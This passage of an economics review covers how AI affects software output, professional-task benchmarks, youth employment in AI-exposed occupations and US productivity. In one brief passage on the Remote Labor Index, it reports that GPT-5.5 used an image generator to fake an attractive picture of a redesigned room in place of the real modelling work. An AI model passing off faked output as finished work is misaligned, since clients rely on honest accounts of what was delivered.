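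| Share of pull requests that received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is only partly reassuring, because a fault in code that nobody read closely may take longer to surface. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the latter estimate is uncertain. Many established firms depend on software written long before 2022. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case and its results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

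### From written code to software that people use

Pull requests are an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues traced the effect of AI through to published software. They used the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's records of who used which tools. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. To check that the method wasn't just picking up busy periods, they also ran it on coding tools without AI.

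They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take an assignment and work alone. A developer who had adopted all three produced the following, compared with a developer who had none:

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
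| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to 30% more releases, which are versions of the software packaged for people to use. The count may understate the gain because a release can contain more improvements than it used to, but the gap between code and releases is hard to dismiss because it also appears for each generation of tools separately. Autocomplete alone more than tripled the lines of code and raised releases by 10%.

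The researchers also found that more new apps have appeared on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, with little change on a fourth site, SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, but the researchers can't separate these explanations with their data. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable with only a dozen users.

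According to a study that Demirer and colleagues cite, language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the average quality of new books fell.

### Why a much faster task can add so little

Suppose a software team needs ten working days to add a feature, three of which go on writing the code. AI then makes the writing twice as fast. The last column assumes that there is also more code to check, so review takes half as long again:

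| Stage | Before AI | Writing twice as fast | Writing twice as fast, review slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what to build | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Writing the code | 3 days | 1.5 days | 1.5 days |
| Review and corrections | 2 days | 2 days | 3 days |
| Testing | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Release | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 10 days | 8.5 days | 9.5 days |

Doubling the speed of one stage cuts the total by 15%, or by 5% if review slows down. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the feature would still take seven days. In general, if a stage takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, then

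new total time = old total time × (1 − s + s/k)

Specialisation can make the loss larger. For example, a team might have four programmers who each write ten changes a week and two reviewers who can each check 22. The team finishes 40 changes a week. If AI doubles the programmers' speed, they submit 80, but the reviewers can check only 44, so output rises by 10% and a queue builds up. To get half of the programmers' gain, the firm has to move one of them to reviewing, which raises output to 60.

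Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly each stage depends on people. Their model resembles Jones and Tonetti's, with weak links arranged in a sequence, and the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human effort that follows comes out at 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

Y = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI-written material and H is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. Doubling X raises Y by 21%. Making X unlimited raises it by only 26%.

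Other losses occur outside the production process. Programmers also spend time in meetings, on design and on training colleagues, and faster coding doesn't shorten any of that. More changes also mean that more people have to coordinate their work. A finished product still needs buyers, who may not want another photo-editing app when many already exist.

These limits can loosen. When human review became the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied, the company shifted much of it to AI within months, and merging kept pace. Demirer and colleagues also found that agents reach later stages of production than autocomplete did. An elasticity estimated on the tools of 2022 to early 2026 may therefore poorly predict what happens once AI can test and release software, not just write it.

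### Can AI complete a whole assignment?

Researchers also give AI entire pieces of professional work and compare the results with a person's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review of three such tests that Brand and Burnham (2026) wrote for Epoch AI, gives the best scores in February 2026, and several have risen sharply since:

| Test | Kind of work | Average time a person needs | Best score, February 2026 | Best later score in 2026 |
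|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and documents, 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% | 84.9% (April) |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% | 75.5% (September, revised test) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 4% | 15.8% (July) |

In one task from OpenAI's GDPval, an account manager at a medical equipment firm has to prepare a quote that meets international standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of tasks on which they prefer the AI's or call it a tie. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. In APEX-Agents, an AI grader checks the work against a list of facts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 75.5%, but this comes from a later version of the test, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier 30%.

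The Remote Labor Index is closest to a market transaction. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought 240 completed projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, along with the original instructions and files. Typical projects include redesigning an engagement ring around a different stone and animating a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an average price of $633, although half the projects cost $200 or less. AI systems attempt the same projects, and three trained reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

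When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a July score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, more than a sixfold rise in under a year. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best success rate is probably already higher.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so the tests evidently measure very different things. GDPval tasks mostly end in a text or an office file, which suits language models. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require design programs that AI still uses clumsily. When asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 produced a crude model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. AI did no worse on the freelance projects that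 had taken people longest.

Checking the result is also a problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models' work, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%. Clients who can't judge the work themselves will therefore need a person to do it.

Low reliability also makes AI expensive. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who gave it every project and spent the full budget each time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer who delivers. A client who knew which projects suited AI would pay far less. At a 50% success rate, for example, the same budget would work out to $300 per acceptable result.

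The research firm SemiAnalysis built a harder test from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% at the start of November. Three weeks later a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest score.

### Saved hours and lost work

When AI saves employees time, the firm still pays their salaries. If ten people each save a tenth of their week, the hours add up to one full-time job, but each person still has work to do. To cut a position, the firm has to divide one person's remaining work among the other nine, who may not know how to do it. The firm may prefer to keep all ten and ask them to do more work.

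When AI can complete a whole assignment, the client doesn't have to hire anyone. This is Imas's threshold, the automation of the last human task. Freelancers reach it sooner than employees because clients hire them by the project. A rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is therefore more worrying for illustrators and animators than a much larger time saving would be for someone with a permanent job.

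Even with a perfect score, AI could not necessarily replace all these people. The index leaves out physical work and projects done directly with the client, such as tutoring, and it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. In all three of the tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the AI gets complete instructions at the start, while real clients change their minds and forget to mention things. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to turn professionals into people who delegate to AI and check its work. That sounds right for a lawyer with long-standing clients, but it is less reassuring for someone who sells logos to strangers.

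*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's agent Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. This measures what people asked for, not whether they could use the results. OpenAI found that business departments where a new model had improved most on GDPval tended to increase their use of its advanced models fastest, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between them (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months*, 2026).

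So far, demand for freelancers seems to be changing in kind as well as under threat. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from that kind of work, and some freelancers could be getting bigger projects while others get fewer.

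Productivity studies rarely track hiring or prices, so they can't show how many people employers will want, though He and colleagues' figures offer a hint. Pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of them may have been managers who had written little code before, and the company might have hired even more developers without AI. Its gains may also have come partly at the expense of competitors, as happened with manufacturers that bought robots early. Once competitors have the same tools, prices are likely to fall, and the number of programmers will depend on how much more software customers buy as a result.

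## What payroll and government records show about jobs and pay

Productivity studies rarely track hiring and pay, but payroll and government records cover both across millions of jobs. In the United States, these records show no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, but young workers in those occupations have fallen well behind others of the same age. Economists disagree about how much of this gap is due to AI, partly because their studies compare different groups of people.

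### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million people in the United States. The title compares young workers to the canaries whose collapse warned miners of gas. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025 and updated it a year later with data up to June 2026.

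The researchers followed only firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021, which employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at any time. Following the same firms avoids counting a new ADP client's existing workers as new hires, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed. About 30% of the records had no job title, so the researchers filled in the occupation from the same worker's other months where they could.

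They ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into five groups with equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results every month, 38.3% of the sample worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations in November 2022 and 6.4% worked in the least exposed fifth. A second measure comes from Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. It separates requests in which a person hands a whole task to the AI from those in which the person and the AI work on the task together.

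Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew more slowly, by about 4%, but there was no mass displacement.

### Where the 19% comes from

The picture is very different for workers aged 22–25:

| Occupations | Jobs held by 22–25-year-olds, November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
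| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would have been 110 of them. There were 89, so

shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35–49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%, similar to the growth in less exposed occupations.

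The 19% gap compares young people's employment in more exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, so it can widen without anyone being out of work. About half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a customer service agent lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If each group started with 100 workers and five people made that switch, the groups would stand at 95 and 105, a shortfall of almost 10%. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, though employment grew in every older age group.

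The effect on total employment is also small because few workers are this young. They held 7.4% of the sample's jobs in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, that would be about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample.

On the simple comparison, the gap grew from 15%, with data up to July 2025, to 19%. The 2025 edition's headline figure was 13%, but that came from a regression that compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm, so that a struggling firm that cut every kind of job would not distort the result. The authors now lead with the simple comparison because it involves no modelling choices.

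The within-firm result has also become less secure. The researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, then reran the 2025 regression. The estimated fall for the most exposed fifth was about 5%, less than half the earlier estimate and no longer clearly different from zero. For the next fifth it was about 12%, slightly larger than before. With looser rules about which firms to include, the falls were about 7% and 11%, and both were statistically significant. There is still evidence that young people in exposed jobs lost ground within firms, but the estimated size of the fall depends a good deal on how researchers process the data.

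### Hiring, automation and pay

Employers have mostly reduced these jobs by hiring fewer people. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at all ages. Departures of young workers slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what a wave of layoffs would produce. The gap between these occupations came from hiring instead. However, a study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

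The losses are also concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. The researchers compared occupations by considering together how much people used Claude for the work, how often they delegated tasks to it, and how often they worked alongside it. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on delegation. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26–30 and close to zero after 40. Among workers in their forties, job growth was slightly faster in occupations where people worked alongside Claude more often.

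This age pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously harm young people in exactly the occupations where people delegate tasks to AI. One possible reason for the pattern is that AI reproduces codified knowledge, such as that from textbooks, better than the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. Davis, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, finds that wages are rising in AI-exposed occupations that highly value experience. The link between codified knowledge and weak youth employment is harder to interpret, because it is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for how many graduates work in each occupation.

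Young women have lost more ground than young men, largely because more of them work in occupations exposed to AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates that 43.8% of young women and 32.4% of young men work in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Pay has changed much less than employment. New hires in their early twenties start on similar real pay whether or not their occupation is exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small and appeared at all ages. The records cover only base salary, so they miss any cuts to bonuses, overtime and share awards, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations.

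### Reasons for caution about the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. The cause is hard to identify partly because exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It then fell by about 30 points from its mid-2020 peak. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, so by November 2022 the gap between the two groups was back to its 2018–19 level. The other 17 points came afterwards. A return to normal should have stopped at the 2018–19 level, so something else must have pushed employment in exposed jobs down further.

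Education is a more serious problem. Graduates make up at most 35% of the workforce in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing occupations by exposure partly means comparing them by education. When the researchers control for the share of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18% to 9%. In another version of the sample, it falls from 19% to 6% and is no longer clearly different from zero.

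Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. If AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30.

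National surveys also show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the Census Bureau, the gap was only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the ADP gap is 7 points but exposed jobs in the survey grew 25 points faster than unexposed ones.

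The ADP sample has too many young workers from the first group of industries, too few from the second, and few small firms. Some young people whom large companies would once have hired may now work in schools, hospitals or start-ups that the sample hardly covers. Part of the discrepancy is an artefact of a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration and therefore how it weights survey answers. Without those weights, the survey gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The 19% figure therefore describes mostly large, established employers well, but is probably too high for the country as a whole.

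### Government records and firms that adopt AI

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, avoids ADP's sampling problem by using government records that match workers to their employers. These records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT was released, while employment for the same ages held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is calculated relative to a workforce that had already shrunk.

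Neither study has data on which employers use AI. For *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched almost 200 million US job advertisements and found 10,433 firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations. These were 3.7% of the firms in the sample but had 16% of its jobs. The researchers then used LinkedIn profiles to count junior and senior staff at these adopting firms and at non-adopting ones.

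Junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment showed no similar change. The researchers found the same result when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm at the same time, which rules out poor performance by adopters as the explanation. Junior staff left adopters less often than before, but hiring fell by much more. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' advertisements for junior jobs.

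The decline began surprisingly early, in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and few companies could have automated much with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. This would make sense even before the technology worked, because it is easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone later. If firms overestimated AI, some of those jobs could come back. But the early decline could also have causes unrelated to AI. In the Stanford lab's own data, with the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab attributes the earlier part mostly to other factors.

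Klein Teeselink's study of the United Kingdom, which Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, also links AI to lower junior employment. A Swedish study described in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago, found that employers exposed to AI hired markedly fewer people aged 22–25, while the change in departures was only about a quarter as large. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first. American employers face far fewer restrictions on dismissal but also adjusted through hiring, so dismissal law is unlikely to be the main reason that young people already in work have mostly kept their jobs.

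### Danish workers who use chatbots

The strongest evidence that AI has changed little so far comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Their late-2024 survey drew 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark could link each response to official monthly records of the worker's earnings, hours and occupation, so the researchers knew who used AI and what happened to their pay.

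By then, about 43% of employers in these occupations encouraged staff to use chatbots. Among workers whose employers also provided a chatbot and training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Chatbot users earned 9% more than non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT's release. Difference-in-differences estimates of the change since then are close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages. They rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after the release. The researchers also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large time savings. Almost 98% of users reported that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

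Workers' tasks did change. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that encouraged or supported chatbot use, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. Marketing staff wrote prompts and revised the results, legal staff drew up rules for using AI, and teachers tried to detect homework written by chatbots. Around 35% of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or handling ethics and compliance. Some non-users also had new work, including one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot. This is small-scale reinstatement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, although checking a pupil's essay for signs of AI adds work without obviously adding output.

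Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, by roughly four full-time-equivalent workers per hundred. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them into better jobs by supplying knowledge they lacked. But people usually change occupation for better pay even without AI, and newcomers to a job may have more use for a chatbot. The comparison with all employed workers doesn't separate these possibilities.

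Early-career employment has fallen in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, as it has in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether it fell more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and found no difference. Given their margin of error, young workers' share of jobs could have fallen by at most a third of a percentage point more at those workplaces than at others. Since 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, that could lower the overall share by about 0.14 points. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points, so differences between workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't can explain at most about a quarter of the decline.

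### Industries that added jobs

Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found a more positive result by comparing whole industries. According to ProMarket's summary of their research, output, employment and wages have all risen in industries exposed to generative AI, although most of the extra revenue has gone to profits. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) notes that they used difference-in-differences across sectors, whereas the Stanford study compares occupations. In Finland, Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen found that pay rose faster for highly exposed employees between 2022 and 2024, according to ITIF (2025).

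An industry can add jobs overall while employing fewer young workers. In an industry with 100 jobs, eight of them held by people in their early twenties, a 19% fall in young workers' employment and 4% growth in everyone else's would leave about 102 jobs. Cheaper output may have brought in more customers, as in the clerks' office, and firms may have met the extra demand with experienced staff who use AI. Industry comparisons can also mislead because exposed industries include those that build and sell AI. An investment boom could raise hiring and pay there, which would be little evidence about workers elsewhere.

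The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used government wage data by occupation and industry. They found that pay, relative to what it would otherwise have been, was 4.9% lower at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. In data on job advertisements and career histories, advertised pay was 8.7% lower and starting pay 10.8% lower. The employment result is consistent with the Stanford study, which also found little change when it included all ages. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and young people's starting pay. The ADP sample contains mostly large firms that survived the whole period, which might have protected starting salaries better than other employers did, though no one has yet shown that this explains the difference.

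### Why comparing users misses what comparing occupations finds

Comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't misses any change in hiring that affects both groups equally. Suppose every employer of junior accountants expects AI to do much of the accountants' work soon, and each hires 10% fewer of them, but only half of the employers already use AI. A researcher who compares the two halves finds no difference and concludes that adopting AI had no effect. Another who compares accounting with plumbing finds the 10% fall.

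The second researcher has the opposite problem, because the 10% also includes the effects of anything else that hurt accountants more than plumbers in those years, such as higher interest rates.

Comparing firms can also exaggerate the damage. If AI adopters and their rivals each used to hire 100 juniors, and ten of those jobs move from adopters to rivals, the adopters now hire 18% fewer juniors than the rivals even though total hiring hasn't changed. Economists call the unmeasured change that all firms share the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard think it is small in Denmark, because exposed occupations have stayed at 20% of the country's hours and earnings, and because nearly all non-users said AI had not affected their pay. Neither check is very informative about young people who were never hired.

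The Danish analysis of earnings also leaves out graduates who failed to get a job in one of the 11 occupations, because the survey covered only people who had one in 2024. The separate analysis of workplaces does include hiring. Its results contrast with those of Hosseini and Lichtinger, who also compare firms, but the two studies define adoption very differently. The American adopters are a small group of mostly large firms that were recruiting specialists to change how they work. The Danish adopters are nearly half of all workplaces, and some did little more than tell staff that chatbots were welcome. About 41% of workers at Danish workplaces with no chatbot policy, tools or training had used a chatbot anyway, so any difference between adopters and non-adopters there is likely to be small.

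Even the job cuts found in the American firm study explain only part of the youth employment gap. If adopters employ about 16% of junior workers and cut those jobs by 9%, while other firms change nothing, total junior employment falls by about 1.4%. The ADP shortfall equals about 12% of all jobs held by 22–25-year-olds. The two samples define young workers differently, but that can hardly account for the difference between 1.4% and 12%. Most of the shortfall must come from firms that use AI without advertising for specialists, firms that expect to use it, or causes other than AI.

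National differences probably matter less than the periods the data cover. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and the earnings results are similar for teachers, whose pay is set by collective agreements, and software developers, who negotiate individually. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot. The gap in the Stanford study widened through the following eighteen months, as agents became common.

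### What else could have reduced entry-level hiring

Higher interest rates may explain part of the relative fall in young people's employment, because the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little AI exposure, and controlling for that sensitivity leaves the Stanford estimate almost unchanged. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the latest increases affected office work. Tucker, using a different method, attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall to monetary policy. The employment gap has kept growing since rates started to come down.

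The gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. If those firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks explained the gap, leaving them out should have removed most of it.

Remote work is a possible alternative explanation for weak junior hiring, since employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring largely disappears after accounting for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on ADP records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work faded. The formula was identical, so the difference must come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and measured seniority by role, while the ADP records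 give people's ages. There is also evidence that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that American employers are hiring fewer people of every kind, which hurts those looking for a first job more than those who already have one. It could also hurt exposed occupations more, because many require a degree and so depend on recruiting people aged 22 to 25. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, identifies the low hiring rate as a major cause of graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries. The high-tech finding is only limited support for this explanation, because the Stanford gap exists outside those industries. A shortage of graduate openings also would not explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues find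 a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18–21-year-olds.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* examined several explanations together, including weaker overall demand for labour, growing demand for AI skills, and the decline of manufacturing jobs. Higher Ed Dive reports that in it, Rodgers and Kassens linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18–24-year-olds to the demand for AI skills. CIO Dive reports that this measure tracks the skills employers ask for in job advertisements and doesn't show whether they are using AI to automate jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in the unemployment rate for recent graduates as a whole in the summer of 2026.

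### A test that would separate the explanations

Each explanation implies a different pattern of junior hiring:

| Main cause | Where junior hiring should fall most | When it should recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI does junior work | At firms that have put AI to use, in the tasks it takes over | When new junior tasks appear |
| Firms expect AI to do junior work | In exposed jobs at all firms, before they adopt it | If AI disappoints them |
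| Interest rates | At firms that depend on borrowing, whatever their exposure | After rates fall |
| Remote work | In remote jobs, including those AI can't do | When teams return to the office |
| A general hiring slowdown | In any job that people enter in their early twenties | When overall hiring picks up |

To tell these patterns apart, researchers need records that cover every employer and include each worker's age and occupation, when each firm began using AI, and what the firm used it for. ADP's records lack adoption dates because the company removes its clients' names before sharing the data. The Census records lack occupations. Denmark's records come closest to including all of this, and extending its survey and registers through 2026 would show whether the results for early chatbots still hold for agents.

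Better records would not solve the problem that firms choose when to adopt AI. The most convincing test would offer AI tools to employers at random and vary the share of employers who get them across local labour markets. Comparing firms within a town would show how adoption affects a firm's own hiring, while a comparison of towns where many employers got the tools with towns where few did would show whether the young people those firms turned away found work elsewhere. The test would have to follow everyone in the area looking for a first job, because the people who matter most here, those a firm didn't hire, don't appear on its payroll.

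## What national statistics and employers report

National household surveys include people who have not been hired, because interviewers ask whether people have a job and, if not, whether they are looking for one. In late 2026 these surveys show low unemployment in the United States and no clear effect of AI. These results are only partly reassuring, because the labour force is shrinking and AI could have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without visibly changing the national figures.

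### A falling unemployment rate with no new jobs

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) also reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the government lowered its job counts for September and October by 78,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%. Unemployment was at its lowest since January 2025, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The rate first published for November 2025 was 4.6%, according to Calculated Risk (2025) in *November Employment Report*.

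Unemployment can fall without anyone finding work because of how statisticians define it:

unemployment rate = people looking for work / (people with jobs + people looking for work)

In a town where 95 people have jobs and five are looking, the unemployment rate is 5%. If one of the five stops looking, four people out of 99 are unemployed, and the rate drops to about 4%.

The national unemployment rate also seems to have fallen because fewer people were looking for work. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which implies a labour force of roughly 172 million. The labour force had shrunk by 178,000 people in a month and by about a million in a year. If that million had stayed and looked for work without success, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%, the same as a year before. On these rough figures, the number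 of people with jobs barely changed.

However, many of the missing million probably didn't give up looking for work. Some will have retired, and far fewer immigrants are arriving to replace them. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), puts net immigration near zero. He thinks the latest three-month average job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

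Economists disagree about whether hiring is slow because workers are scarce or because demand for them is weak. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics calls the report strong, arguing that an economy can't add many jobs when most people who want one already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union says the country is stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation, and *A weakening labor market* (Gould, 2026) also takes the gloomier view. Long notes that wages are growing more slowly than at any time in over five years, which suggests weak demand is part of the reason, since employers should be bidding up pay if workers are scarce. But the evidence on pay is mixed, because a broader official measure of hourly compensation rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter.

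A firm that stops hiring because AI does the work lowers the job count just as a firm that can't find applicants does. So to detect AI's effect on jobs in national figures, economists have to look at productivity or compare workers whose jobs are exposed to AI with other workers.

### How much of the productivity growth comes from AI?

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An annual rate shows what would happen if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. The preliminary estimate had been 3.6%, and a revision that large is a good reason not to build much on a single quarter. Longer periods are more informative:

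| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade and is now slightly above its long-run average. Manufacturing productivity, however, fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

The timing makes it hard to attribute most of the rise in US productivity to AI. A *Financial Times* analysis, summarised in Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), dates the start of the rise to 2022, when interest rates were rising and AI agents did not yet exist. It also found little sign of a similar rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy the same AI tools. American firms have adopted AI faster, but probably not by enough to explain the whole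 difference.

Eric Basmajian of EPB Research tried to isolate AI's part by grouping the three industries that use it most: information, professional services and finance. Since the end of 2022, their output per worker has grown about 5% a year, compared with 2.2% from 2005 to 2022. In the rest of the private economy, growth rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Growth therefore accelerated by 2.8 percentage points in the AI-heavy group and by 0.5 elsewhere. If the 0.5 reflects whatever helped everyone, AI could account for at most the other 2.3 points. These industries produce about a quarter of private output, so

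possible contribution of AI ≈ 2.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.6 percentage points a year

That would be about eight times what Acemoglu expected and close to Aghion and Bunel's middle estimate. But those two estimates are of total factor productivity (TFP), while Basmajian's figures measure output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. The 0.6 figure is probably too high anyway, because it includes the effects of everything else that set these industries apart. For example, technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which raised output per worker independently of AI.

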